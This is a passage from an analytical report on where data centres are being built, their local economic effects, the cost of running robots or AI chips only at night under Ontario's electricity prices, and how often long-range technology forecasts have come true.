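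The word "rural" also covers many kinds of places. The Census Bureau counts a place as rural if it is outside any built-up area with at least 5,000 people or 2,000 homes, so a field just past the last suburb can qualify. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses data on census tracts, small areas with a few thousand residents each. Centres that opened between 2010 and 2023 were in tracts with an average of 1,534 people per square kilometre, compared with 383 for those due between 2026 and 2030. The lower figure is still about ten times the density of the United States as a whole, although a few crowded tracts may pull the average up. The tracts with planned centres also have slightly higher median incomes than those without any, so they are often not the struggling places that forecasters hoped to help.

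Capacity figures show the same movement. Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, reports for the property company JLL that North America had 66 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction in mid-2026. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. JLL puts 77 per cent of that capacity in "frontier markets" such as West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas, which are outside the established hubs. Not all of these places are rural, and the established hubs were still adding about 15 gigawatts.

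For comparison, Northern Virginia, the world's largest hub, has nearly 7 gigawatts on JLL's count. CBRE's *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026) gives 4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up 37 per cent in a year. The two property companies evidently count different buildings. Northern Virginia became a hub because internet networks connect to each other there and federal agencies are close by, and each new data centre gives the next one more to connect to.

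Data centres also cluster in the new places. Pew found that nine in ten were within five miles of another. According to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets*, twenty markets held 60 per cent of the world's hyperscale capacity in early 2026, with 17 per cent in Northern Virginia and greater Beijing. Some of these markets are whole American states, which makes the capacity look more concentrated than it is. Even allowing for that, the figures suggest that new clusters are forming outside cities rather than data centres spreading evenly across the countryside.

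If companies built everything they have announced, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues calculate, American data centres would use 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about half of what the whole country uses now. They compare this with a projection of 606 terawatt-hours by the consulting firm McKinsey. If McKinsey is roughly right, most of the announced capacity will be built late or never. The forecast that data centres would move to the countryside has come true for new construction, but not yet for the industry as a whole.

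### Jobs per billion dollars

| | Investment | Permanent jobs | Jobs per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hyperscale campus, from Bahar and Wright | $0.5 to $2 billion | 50 to 200 | about 100 |
| Data centres with state subsidies in Illinois | $5.4 billion | 339 | 63 |
| Model of a 100-megawatt AI centre in Brazil | 25 billion reais, about $5 billion | 1,860 | about 370 |

The Illinois numbers come from the campaign group Good Jobs First, via *Plan of Record*, a research plan from the American Institute for Economic Research. The Brazilian estimate comes from a study that two companies, including the data-centre operator Scala, paid a consultancy to do. *Data Centers* (2026), which is broadly favourable to the industry, cites the estimate with a warning about its method.

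That method is an input–output model, which starts with what a project will spend, assumes that some share of the money stays in the area, and converts this into jobs at suppliers and in shops. *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, by Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University in Indiana, explains that the model wrongly assumes every vacancy becomes an extra job for the region, as if idle workers were always ready to fill it. In practice, a technician who joins a data centre may leave a job at the local hospital.

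Building a data center employs far more people than running it, but only for a while. Oklahoma State University Extension's *The Economics of Data Centers* gives the example of an AI campus in Abilene, Texas, which had more than 1,500 construction workers and was expected to need 100 workers once it opened. Many of the builders are specialists who come from elsewhere and leave when the work is done.

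*Data Centers* makes the best case for the other side, arguing that a data centre serves other businesses, so people should also count the jobs it makes possible elsewhere. This is a fair point for a national government, but a town can't tax a software company in another state.

### Comparing counties

A better way to measure the local benefit of a data centre is to estimate what would have happened without it. Researchers do this by comparing the area with similar places that didn't get one, and their results depend heavily on which places they choose.

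| Study | Compared with | Effect on local jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Hicks, Texas | Texas counties without new centres | Nothing measurable |
| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties with no centre | Up 4.1% in metropolitan counties, negligible in less populous ones |
| Bahar and Wright, May 2026 | A weighted mix of counties with no centre | Up 4 to 5%, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county |
| Bahar and Wright, revised | Places where companies announced a centre, then cancelled it | About 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county |

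Hicks reported his result in *A Data Center Study* (Ball State Center for Business and Economic Research, 2025). He allows for one possible exception. His earlier paper, as Bahar and Wright describe it, suggests the exception may be professional and technical work near very large data centres.

The change in Bahar and Wright's estimate is the most instructive part of the table. Companies build data centres in places with power, land and recent growth, so those places would probably have done well anyway. In their May version, a simple comparison gave a 15 per cent rise in jobs, and matching each county with others on the same growth path cut that to 4 to 5 per cent. For Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, they compared built sites with 52 cancelled projects that had passed the same tests for power and land. The new estimate covers data processing and telecommunications,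 so it isn't directly comparable with the 4,400, but it is also lower than their nearest earlier figure, about 500 jobs in the information sector. They also found no change in wages and a 2 to 5 per cent rise in house prices.

Cancelled projects aren't a perfect comparison either. Some may have failed because the local economy was weakening or residents objected, and 52 is a small sample. Still, places that companies nearly chose are probably a better comparison than places they never considered.

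Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, are more positive. They find lasting gains in jobs and the number of businesses, along with higher house prices, greater use of public water and, later, higher electricity prices. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, also find gains on average, but almost all in metropolitan counties.

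Their explanation is similar to Marshall's. A city has the contractors, equipment suppliers and engineers that a data centre needs, so more of the money stays there. In a rural county, the company brings them in from outside, and a technician who drives in for the day adds little demand for local housing or restaurants. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* adds that Yue and Zeng did find a small fall in unemployment in non-metropolitan counties.

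Bahar and Wright's May version seems to contradict this, since it shows a larger percentage gain in "rural" counties than in urban ones. But their "rural" counties are the half that had fewer jobs before the first data centre arrived, and some of those are medium-sized towns or suburbs.

### Taxes and power bills

Promoters have a better case on tax revenue. Data centres and their equipment are expensive, and they add no pupils to local schools. The Meta campus near Social Circle, Georgia, pays about $10 million a year in property tax, according to a local development official quoted by Georgia Tech. In Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, Hicks said a centre could leave residents significantly better off if it paid its full property taxes, covered the cost of its power and water connections, and shielded its neighbours from noise, but he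 stressed that results vary widely.

Many data centres don't pay full taxes, because at least 35 American states offer them special breaks. Virginia's sales-tax exemption alone cost the state about $1.6 billion in the 2025 financial year. In Illinois the subsidy came to about $1.4 million per job, and some of the centres might have come without it. The AIER plan cites research by Timothy Bartik in which incentives changed roughly 12 per cent of companies' location decisions. If that held for Illinois, each job the subsidy brought in cost nearly $12 million. Bahar and Wright estimate that incentives equal only about 2 per cent of construction spending in the typical hyperscale county, which is another reason to doubt that they change many decisions about the largest campuses.

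A data center campus can be a good deal for its county, which collects property tax, but a bad one for its state, which gives up sales tax on billions of dollars of equipment.

Electricity has the same problem of who pays. Yue and Zeng found that retail prices rose by about 5 per cent after a data centre opened, in counties where the utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect. This estimate could miss costs shared across a region, because comparing two counties can't detect a cost that residents of both pay. In PJM, a grid that serves 65 million people in 13 states, the cost of securing power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Brookings attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centres, which is about $8 billion, or roughly $125 per person.

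### Meta in Sarpy County

Meta, then called Facebook, announced and broke ground on a campus in Papillion, Nebraska, in 2017. According to a caption to an article by Bahar and Wright in *Site Selection* magazine, the company has invested more than $2.5 billion there. Construction employed more than 1,300 people at its peak, and the campus has created more than 300 permanent jobs, or about 120 per billion dollars invested. Meta has also given $4.1 million to local schools and charities, about 0.16 per cent of its investment.

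The facts above cover only what Meta did. To find how Meta changed Sarpy County, a forecaster needs a comparison other than a before-and-after count, which would be misleading. Papillion is a suburb of Omaha, and the county's population grew by about 20 per cent between 2010 and 2020, though Meta arrived only in the last few of those years.

The studies give very different answers for Sarpy County. If it has about 80,000 jobs, Yue and Zeng's figure for metropolitan counties implies about 3,300 extra jobs. Bahar and Wright's revised figure for a typical county is 100 to 200, fewer than Meta employs on site, which could be right if many of the staff left other local jobs. The larger estimate includes growth from data centres that came later, and Google has since built in Papillion too. The true number probably lies between the two, but neither is a measurement of Sarpy itself.

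Even the larger estimate wouldn't support a forecast about remote towns, because the campus is near a city of about half a million people that has the contractors and engineers Yue and Zeng think make the difference.

### Opposition

JLL reports that 79 per cent of Americans support US leadership in AI, but only 14 per cent support building data centres in their own community. Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey in which rural residents were the most worried group. Their main concern was electricity costs, followed by the loss of farmland and water use.

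Even basic facts are often disputed. The minutes of a water board meeting in Hood County, Texas, record a developer's request for 150,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 500 households use. The developer later told The Texas Tribune (2026) that this was a mistake and that three data centres together would need less than 50,000. A small county may have few staff who can check such a claim. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues warn that the industry is moving toward the communities least equipped to negotiate with it.

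Some places still want the investment. In Maine, legislators voted in 2026 for the first statewide pause on new data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a $550 million project to convert a closed mill in Jay. A few dozen jobs and a new taxpayer may be worth having in a town that has already lost its main employer.

Local opposition can change how a forecast turns out. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that cancellations of AI data centres quadrupled in 2025, and that local opposition ended more than $170 billion of announced investment across 46 projects. Carbon Direct is a consultancy that advises companies on such problems, so it has a reason to stress them. But the scenarios about robot factories leave out local opposition, and neighbours could object to a noisy unstaffed factory for the same reasons they object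 to a data centre.

### What data centres say about robot factories

Data centres are close to the unstaffed plant that Fang and colleagues imagine. They need few workers and a great deal of power, and once companies were free to choose, many built where the power was. This supports the scenario's main economic idea, that other costs decide the location when labour matters less. Most planned sites were rural about twenty years after Google's centre at The Dalles, and a sudden power shortage did much to speed up the change.

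The support is weaker for goods. A data centre sends its output to customers over a network in milliseconds, while a factory has to ship materials in and products out. In the invented comparison of two unstaffed plants, the desert site had an advantage of $1 per unit over the city site, which would have been $4 without freight. Data centres are therefore the easiest case for relocation, and factories that make heavy or urgent goods are harder to relocate.

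The climate claim scores poorly. If dry air were a major advantage for machines, the companies with the most expensive ones should be seeking it out. Of the four frontier areas that JLL names, West Texas is dry and sunny, but Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas are humid. Companies seem to care much more about how soon they can get power. The Atacama would need a quick power connection and a good cable as well as sunshine.

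Lee and colleagues' scenario of robot clusters on the edge of cities, sharing power and equipment, fits the evidence better. The evidence does not support their claim about night work, since a training run uses its chips day and night for months.

For a remote town, the record on local benefit matters most. Rural data centres passed the tests of capability, adoption and relocation, unlike telecottages and workerless factories, but the typical rural county still gained few jobs. A robot factory might do a little better if it bought materials from local mines or farms, or needed frequent repairs. But the fewer people it needs, the more it will resemble a data centre, and the more the town's gain will depend on the tax agreement the town signs before construction starts.

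## Testing the claim that machines will work at night

Data centre owners run their machines day and night, even though power is usually cheaper at night. Lee and colleagues expect robot owners to run their machines mainly at night, partly because of the price of electricity. This claim is the easiest part of their scenario to test, because electricity prices are public and anyone can work out what an idle machine costs.

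### What power costs in Ontario

The two Ontario prices that Lee and colleagues quote, 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour overnight and 15.1 cents at peak times, come from different plans, so no customer could pay both. Homes and small businesses in Ontario can choose between pricing plans, two of which were described in To Do Canada's *Ontario to launch ultra-low overnight electricity rate plans on May 1st* in 2023. On the standard plan, power cost 15.1 cents at the busiest times and 7.4 cents at night. On the new overnight plan, it cost 2.4 cents from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. but 24 cents from 4 to 9 p.m. on weekdays. The error does little to weaken their argument, because the gap between night and peak prices on the overnight plan was wider than the one they gave.

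Prices on that plan have risen since. The 2023 figures in the table come from *Time-of-Use (TOU) rates*, the price history published by the regulator, the Ontario Energy Board. The latest figures come from *Electricity prices and costs*, the price list of Hydro One, a large utility.

| Cents per kilowatt-hour | May 2023 | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night, 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
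| Weekends, 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. | 7.4 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Weekdays, 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. and 9 to 11 p.m. | 10.2 | 15.7 | 14.6 |
| Weekdays, 4 to 9 p.m. | 24.0 | 39.1 | 37.7 |

Ontario tested a similar bargain in a voluntary pilot in 2018 and 2019. The Ontario Energy Board's *Benefits of an Overnight Pricing Plan* (2022) describes how customers accepted a price of about 18 cents at peak times in return for about 2 cents between midnight and 6 a.m. Hydro One now suggests the overnight plan to people who charge electric cars at home. A car is parked all night anyway, so its owner loses nothing by waiting until 11 p.m. to charge it.

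Large factories can't sign up for the household plan, because the Ontario Energy Board sets its prices only for homes and small businesses. Bigger customers usually pay an hourly market price plus a share of the Global Adjustment, a provincial fee that helps to pay for power stations. Many of the largest pay that fee according to how much they use in the five hours of the year when demand is highest, so they gain most by cutting back on a few hot summer days. Because the household plan rewards regular night work more than many factories' bills would, a test using its prices favours the scenario.

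### The cost of a robot that stands idle

Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and draws 3 kilowatts when it works. Leaving out interest and repairs, it costs its owner $54.79 a day whether it works or not. With Lee and colleagues' two prices, and with every daytime hour charged at the peak one, each hour of work costs:

| | Eight hours a night | All day |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $6.85 | $2.28 |
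| Power | $0.07 | $0.33 |
| Total | $6.92 | $2.61 |

Night power is much cheaper, but it is cheaper by cents, while the idle hours cost dollars.

The same comparison gives a rule for any machine. An owner who needs 24 hours of work a day can buy one machine and run it continuously, or buy three and run them only at night. Three machines save 12.7 cents on each of the 16 kilowatt-hours that would otherwise fall in the daytime, for every kilowatt the work needs. That comes to $2.03 a day. In return, the owner has to pay for two extra machines. If K is what a machine costs per day for each kilowatt it draws, night-only running is cheaper when

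2K < $2.03, or K < about $1.02.

The robot's K is $18.26, about 18 times the limit. Using the November 2026 prices and averaging in cheaper weekends raises the limit to about $1.16. To get under it, a robot with the same power draw and lifetime would have to cost about $6,300. A lighter robot would have to be cheaper still because it uses less power. Lee and colleagues list low energy use among the advantages of a robot economy. They may well be right, but the less energy robots use, the less their owners save by waiting for the cheap hours.

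Gearboxes wear out with use, so a robot that works only at night might last 15 years instead of five and do the same total hours of work. Each hour would still cost more than if the robot ran continuously, because the owner pays the $100,000 at the start and takes longer to recover it. At 8 per cent interest, recovering that sum takes $2.86 an hour over five years of continuous work and $4.00 an hour over 15 years of nights. The extra $1.14 is about four times what the owner saves on power. This also assumes that anyone would still want the robot after 15 years.

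Lee and colleagues also write that robots "tend to be more profitable" at night, which is true when one hour is compared with another. At the current prices, the robot uses 11 cents of power in a night hour and $1.13 in the most expensive weekday hour. But an owner who already has the robot gains from running it in any hour when its work is worth more than the power and materials it uses. If an hour of robot work adds $5 of value, the owner will also run it at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday and earn about a dollar less than at midnight.

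A battery would recover part of that dollar. If it costs $250 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, charges at night and empties every weekday evening for ten years, it adds about 10 cents to each kilowatt-hour it stores. Including the power itself, the total is roughly 14 cents, compared with 37.7 cents from the grid. The owner can buy power at night and do the work in the evening, which is much cheaper than owning three robots.

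### The same sum for an AI chip

The invented robot is a good stand-in for an AI chip. 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the research firm Bernstein's estimates for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, a rack of 72 chips with their memory and network equipment. The rack costs about $7.52 million and draws about 220 kilowatts, or about $104,000 and 3.1 kilowatts per chip.

Spread over five years, that is about $18.70 a day per kilowatt, 16 times the limit for night-only running. The chip alone, at $55,000, comes to almost $10 a day. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, puts computing equipment at $30 billion per gigawatt, or about $16 a day per kilowatt.

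Across a whole data centre, too, electricity costs much less than the loss in value of the buildings and equipment. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site full of Rubin racks would spend about $1.3 billion a year on power, even at a rather high 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, while its buildings and equipment would lose about $6.6 billion a year in value. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, which assumes an older Nvidia system and power at 8.34 cents, puts electricity at about 7 per cent of the yearly cost. That share would be nearer 5 per cent if the computers lasted three years, and about 8 per cent if they lasted seven.

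These figures also limit how much cool night air, another of Lee and colleagues' reasons, could save. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads use 14 units of power for every 100 that reach the computers. Even if night air removed all of that overhead, the owner would save less than 1 per cent of the total cost.

Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reports Nvidia's figure that its new rack produces about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model works with) per megawatt as the previous one. Hsiao reads the pitch as treating electricity, not chips, as the scarce resource. Power can be cheap per unit and still hard to get. A company that has waited three years for 100 megawatts has even more reason to use them day and night.

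### When waiting for the night makes sense

Some machines do fall under the limit, mostly cheap ones that use a lot of power. A $900 water heater that draws 4.5 kilowatts and lasts 12 years costs less than 5 cents a day per kilowatt. A $3,500 bitcoin-mining computer that draws 3.5 kilowatts and lasts four years costs about 68 cents. An owner can reasonably leave either one off for much of the day. But the scenario is about robots, which are expensive to build and use only about as much power as a kettle.

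Spare capacity matters more for robots. A street-sweeping robot with only eight hours of work a day will stand idle for 16 hours whenever it works, so moving its work to the night adds no idle time. Sweeping at night instead of during an average weekday would save $4.35 in power, about 8 per cent of the robot's daily cost, and empty roads would help it finish sooner. Cleaning and waste collection are therefore among Lee and colleagues' best examples. Factories are weaker examples, because a factory owner who can sell more goods will usually want the robots to spend their idle hours making them.

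Their rewritten claim, that unstaffed sites in Ontario will use more than half of their electricity between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., now looks hard to meet. Even if machines run flat out for those eight hours, they can run for less than half of the other sixteen, so they would have to stand idle for more than a third of the day.

Lee and colleagues seem to recognise that idle vehicles are expensive, since they want the vans that deliver goods at night to carry passengers by day. They also want firms to share robots, which makes sense for the same reason. Both ideas would spread the work over more hours of the day.

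Grid rules can encourage or discourage running machines at night. Many American firms pay a demand charge, a monthly fee on the most power they draw at any one moment. A plant that needs 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day can draw 1,000 kilowatts continuously, or 3,000 for eight hours a night. At an assumed $15 per kilowatt, working only at night would add $30,000 a month in demand charges, even though the grid has power to spare at 3 a.m. Owens, Schittekatte and Gençer (2024), in *Commercial electric vehicle fleets in U.S. ancillary services markets*, propose relaxing the charge overnight for electric vehicle fleets. They find that fleets would then charge more at night and could earn more by helping to keep the grid stable. Anyone forecasting that machines will work at night should watch for rules like this one.

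### Data centres that switch off for a few hours

Data-centre owners have started to respond to the grid by avoiding its worst hours rather than by moving work to the night. On Bernstein's figures, a kilowatt of Rubin equipment costs about 78 cents an hour whether or not it is running. If its work earns at least that much, stopping every evening to avoid Ontario's price of 37.7 cents per kilowatt-hour would lose money. In Texas, where the wholesale price can reach $5 per kilowatt-hour during a shortage, stopping for an hour or two at that price would save money.

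Agreeing to shut down at times can also bring a site online sooner. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could supply about 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power stations if the new users cut back by an average of 0.25 per cent of their yearly use, equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown. The 100-megawatt campus with $3 billion of chips loses $50 million for every month of delay, while 22 idle hours a year would cost it about $1.5 million.

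In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 chips by a quarter for three hours when demand was high, mostly by slowing or pausing jobs that could wait. Google signed agreements with two American utilities that year to reduce its machine-learning work at busy times. Texas passed a law that requires large new electricity users to be able to cut back in an emergency. These are small steps, and a data centre that cuts its load by a quarter for 22 hours a year still runs day and night the rest of the time.

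Some computing has moved to quiet hours because people ask chatbots fewer questions while they sleep, which leaves spare capacity on the chips that serve them. Several AI companies sell answers at half price to customers who will wait up to a day. Epoch AI assumes in its model that data centres draw 71 per cent of their full power on average, which leaves some capacity to fill. Filling it would bring night-time use closer to daytime use, but would not necessarily move work out of the day.

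### Machine shops and driverless trucks

Machine shops have run unattended at night since at least 1981, when Yamazaki's plant did so, and Shenyang Machine Tool did the same in 2026. People set up the work by day, and the machines continue after they go home. The shops do this mainly to save on labor, and the price of power has little to do with it. If an employer has to pay a machinist an extra $4.50 an hour to work nights, an unattended machine saves the whole wage plus the extra, compared with a few cents saved on power.

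How long a machine can run alone depends on how often it stops. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of jamming during an eight-hour night, and nobody clears it before morning. On average it will run for about 7.6 of the eight hours. Left alone from 5 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday, the same machine has a 56 per cent chance of jamming and runs for about 43 of the 63 hours on average. Shops therefore tend to save their most predictable jobs for the night. They also divide their hours much as Lee and colleagues describe, with people by day and machines by night, but they do so because people still work there. A plant with no people has no day shift to work around, so night no longer has a special role.

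Driverless trucks are a similar case. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks in spring 2025, at first only by day. It added night driving that July. For much of this time an observer sat in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. In early 2026 Aurora extended the service to a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, which takes around 15 hours. A human driver in the United States may drive for only 11 hours before a ten-hour rest, so a lone driver can't make the trip without stopping to rest.

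The main advantage of a driverless truck is that it doesn't have to stop. Aurora added night runs without giving up daytime ones, so its trucks are in use for more hours a day. A firm with more trucks than loads might run them only at night, when the roads are emptier, but a firm with plenty of loads will run them day and night.

### Whether people are leaving the night

Night work in the United States fell long before robots could have been the cause, so a fall alone is weak evidence that machines are taking it over. The economist Daniel Hamermesh found that evening and night work declined sharply between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, most of all among the best paid. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share of full-time employees on shifts outside the ordinary day fell from 17.8 per cent in 1991 to 14.8 per cent in 2004. The simplest explanation is that people dislike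 working at night and, as they grow richer, accept lower pay to avoid it.

Office work, by contrast, has recently spread later into the evening. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that meetings starting after 8 p.m. had risen by 16 per cent in a year, and that 29 per cent of active users of its software went back to their email at around 10 p.m. These figures cover only Microsoft's customers, and they describe the evening rather than the middle of the night. Still, laptops seem to have lengthened the working day, much as phones did. A fall in human night work over the next ten years would be weak evidence for the robot scenario, and forecasters would do better to count the hours that machines run.

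### Neighbours, repair crews and customers

Lee and colleagues describe night as a time when few people are in the machines' way. Most of the people who are out of the way are asleep nearby, and some of them have to be awake for the machines to be useful.

Residents may accept robots on the street more readily at night than by day. *Robots in the City* (2026) collected reactions to photographs of streets with and without robots. One man in his twenties saw a robot as a threat on a safe street by day, but as something to rely on in a dangerous street at night. A woman in her twenties felt safer in the dark near a delivery robot that gave off light, though she didn't trust a humanoid one. These are only a few comments, and they are about photographs, so they don't tell us how residents would react to the noise of robots at night.

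Noise is the harder problem. In 2009 the World Health Organization's European office recommended that night noise outside homes stay below 40 decibels on average, about the level of a quiet library. Ten machines that each produce 35 decibels at a bedroom window produce 45 together. London has restricted heavy lorries at night and at weekends since the 1980s, and the restrictions apply whether or not a person is driving. Because of such limits, some machines will work only by day. Placing clusters beside motorways, as Lee and colleagues do, would avoid most complaints about production, but not about the vans that leave for residential streets at 4 a.m.

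A plant that did most of its work at night would also have most of its breakdowns then, and would need technicians on the shift that people most want to avoid. Remote operators in Manila, where it is afternoon during Ontario's night, could handle the simple jams. For a broken gearbox, someone nearby has to come in at night, or the owner has to wait until morning and lose the cheap hours.

Customers and suppliers also keep machines working in the daytime. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) followed food-delivery robots in two city areas for a week each. The robots worked from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays, which is 35 of the 168 hours in a week. They had plenty of spare capacity, so their owners could have run them at night, when the streets were empty. But shop staff had to load the food, an employee of the robot company watched from a distance in one of the areas, and customers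 wanted lunch at midday.

Delivering only before sunrise adds the cost of extra vans. A van that makes 12 stops an hour can serve 36 homes between 4 and 7 a.m., compared with 144 over a 12-hour day. A company that promised everyone their parcel before breakfast would need four times as many vans, and would have to use them for passengers or other work for the rest of the day.

In 2009 and 2010, a team led by José Holguín-Veras, an engineer at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, offered shops and restaurants in Manhattan money to take deliveries between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m. Trucks moved faster, and drivers collected fewer parking fines. When the payments ended, most of the businesses that had kept staff late to receive goods went back to daytime deliveries. Most of the few that had let the driver in with a key continued taking deliveries at night. A robot that can unload a van and put the goods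 away in a locked shop would let many more businesses receive night deliveries without keeping staff late.

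## Working out how often such forecasts came true

The Manhattan trial is a single case, and estimating a base rate takes many. For a scenario about a robot factory in the Atacama, the reference class could be all long-range technology forecasts, which gives hundreds of cases, most of them about things like aircraft and vaccines. It could instead include only forecasts that a technology would move work to new places. Those are much more similar to the scenario, but there are very few of them, and they can give a base rate several times lower.

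### How often long-range technology forecasts come true

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close to the predicted year. They allowed an error of 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and its due date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones.

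Mullins (2018), a member of that team, later applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Of 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports, 435 could be checked. This time, how far ahead a forecast looked made little difference: 34 per cent succeeded at ten years and 36 per cent beyond twenty. The subject mattered more, with about 37 per cent of technology forecasts succeeding but only 19 per cent of those about the economy (17 of 91). Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time.

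In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight expert judges rate the list, and they found about 45 of the 100 forecasts accurate. The futurist behind the blog Andy Hinesight graded the list again and got similar results. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which would make them badly calibrated.

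About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computing and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright suggests this was because computers had been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters had a steady trend to extend.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from 1990s publications, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for wrong to 1 for entirely true, and gave 637 grades. The average was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts were at least half right. Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

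| | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | about 38% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more | Same | 14% |
| Mullins | Technology, 10 years or more | Same | 37% |
| Mullins | Economy, 10 years or more | Same | 19% |
| Albright | Computing and communication, 33 years | Good average rating from judges | about 80% |
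| Albright | Eight other fields, 33 years | Same | 50% or less |
| Kott and Perconti | Military, mainly information | A working system exists | 0.87 |
| Kott and Perconti | Military, mainly physical | Same | 0.65 |

A robot factory's planning software and cameras resemble the technologies that were forecast more accurately. Its grippers, which have to handle cables and soft seals, are closer to those with less accurate forecasts.

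### Arriving is easier than being used

Much of the difference between 14 per cent and 0.87 comes from what the researchers counted as success. Kott and Perconti accepted a forecast if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, put one on sale, or tried one in operation. Most of their experts therefore gave full marks to the forecast of a robotic ground vehicle for scouting, whether or not armies relied on such vehicles. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption because it depends on wars and politics as well as technology. That makes sense for someone managing military research, but a town considering an industrial park also needs to forecast adoption and its effects.

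Mullins uses flying cars to show the difference between forecasting that a technology will exist and forecasting that it will be common. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

The success rate also depends heavily on whether the deadline counts. In Mullins's main sample of 423 forecasts, 152 events (36 per cent) happened close enough to the predicted date, and 236 (56 per cent) happened at some point, on time or not. Mullins also concluded that forecasters are as likely to be too early as too late, but this applies only to the events that happened, because the other 187 have no date to compare with the forecast.

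Some researchers have also checked forecasts of when technologies would be adopted and what effects they would have. Kott and Perconti describe a forecasting project called TechCast, which predicts when 30 per cent of users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. The project assessed its own work and reported typical errors of one to three years on ten-year forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Work moving out of cities would be one such effect.

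None of these studies measured whether a technology moved work. The closest match is a 1969 United Nations report on the growth of urban and rural populations. Mullins checked 40 of its forecasts and found that 17 succeeded. But the report extended an existing trend toward cities, whereas in the robot scenarios production reverses direction and leaves the places it had been moving to.

### The office jobs that could have gone abroad

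Economists have tested one forecast about the location of work unusually well. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily firms could send the work abroad. A job scored high if it could be done anywhere and customers would hardly notice that the worker was far away. Data entry and programming scored high, while janitorial work scored low because a janitor has to be in the building. Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of American jobs, or roughly 30 to 40 million, were or would become potentially offshorable "within a decade or two".

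In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) matched the offshorability ranking to census figures for 414 occupations and found no relationship between a job's score and its growth since 2007. According to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*, Ozimek had data for 26 occupations in the most offshorable group. Of these, 15 grew and 11 shrank, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next most offshorable group gained more than 1.5 million.

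Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, a website where firms hire freelancers to work remotely, so his employer had reason to welcome the result. But he used public data for the main test, and the result held when he changed the method.

Blinder ranked occupations by how easily their work could be moved abroad, and the share of people working at home rose most in the occupations he ranked as easiest to move. Ozimek refuted the further idea that jobs that could go abroad would shrink in number at home, at least for the first ten years. That doesn't show Blinder was wrong, because he wrote that he made no estimate of how many jobs would actually leave.

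Many readers took that step themselves, but Blinder encouraged them. In slides for a November 2007 talk, he wrote that he believed offshoring would eventually become "a very large phenomenon". Governing (2019) later quoted him admitting that he had expected the gap in labour costs to push the work "to India rather than to South Dakota". Most remote workers stayed much closer to their offices than even South Dakota would suggest.

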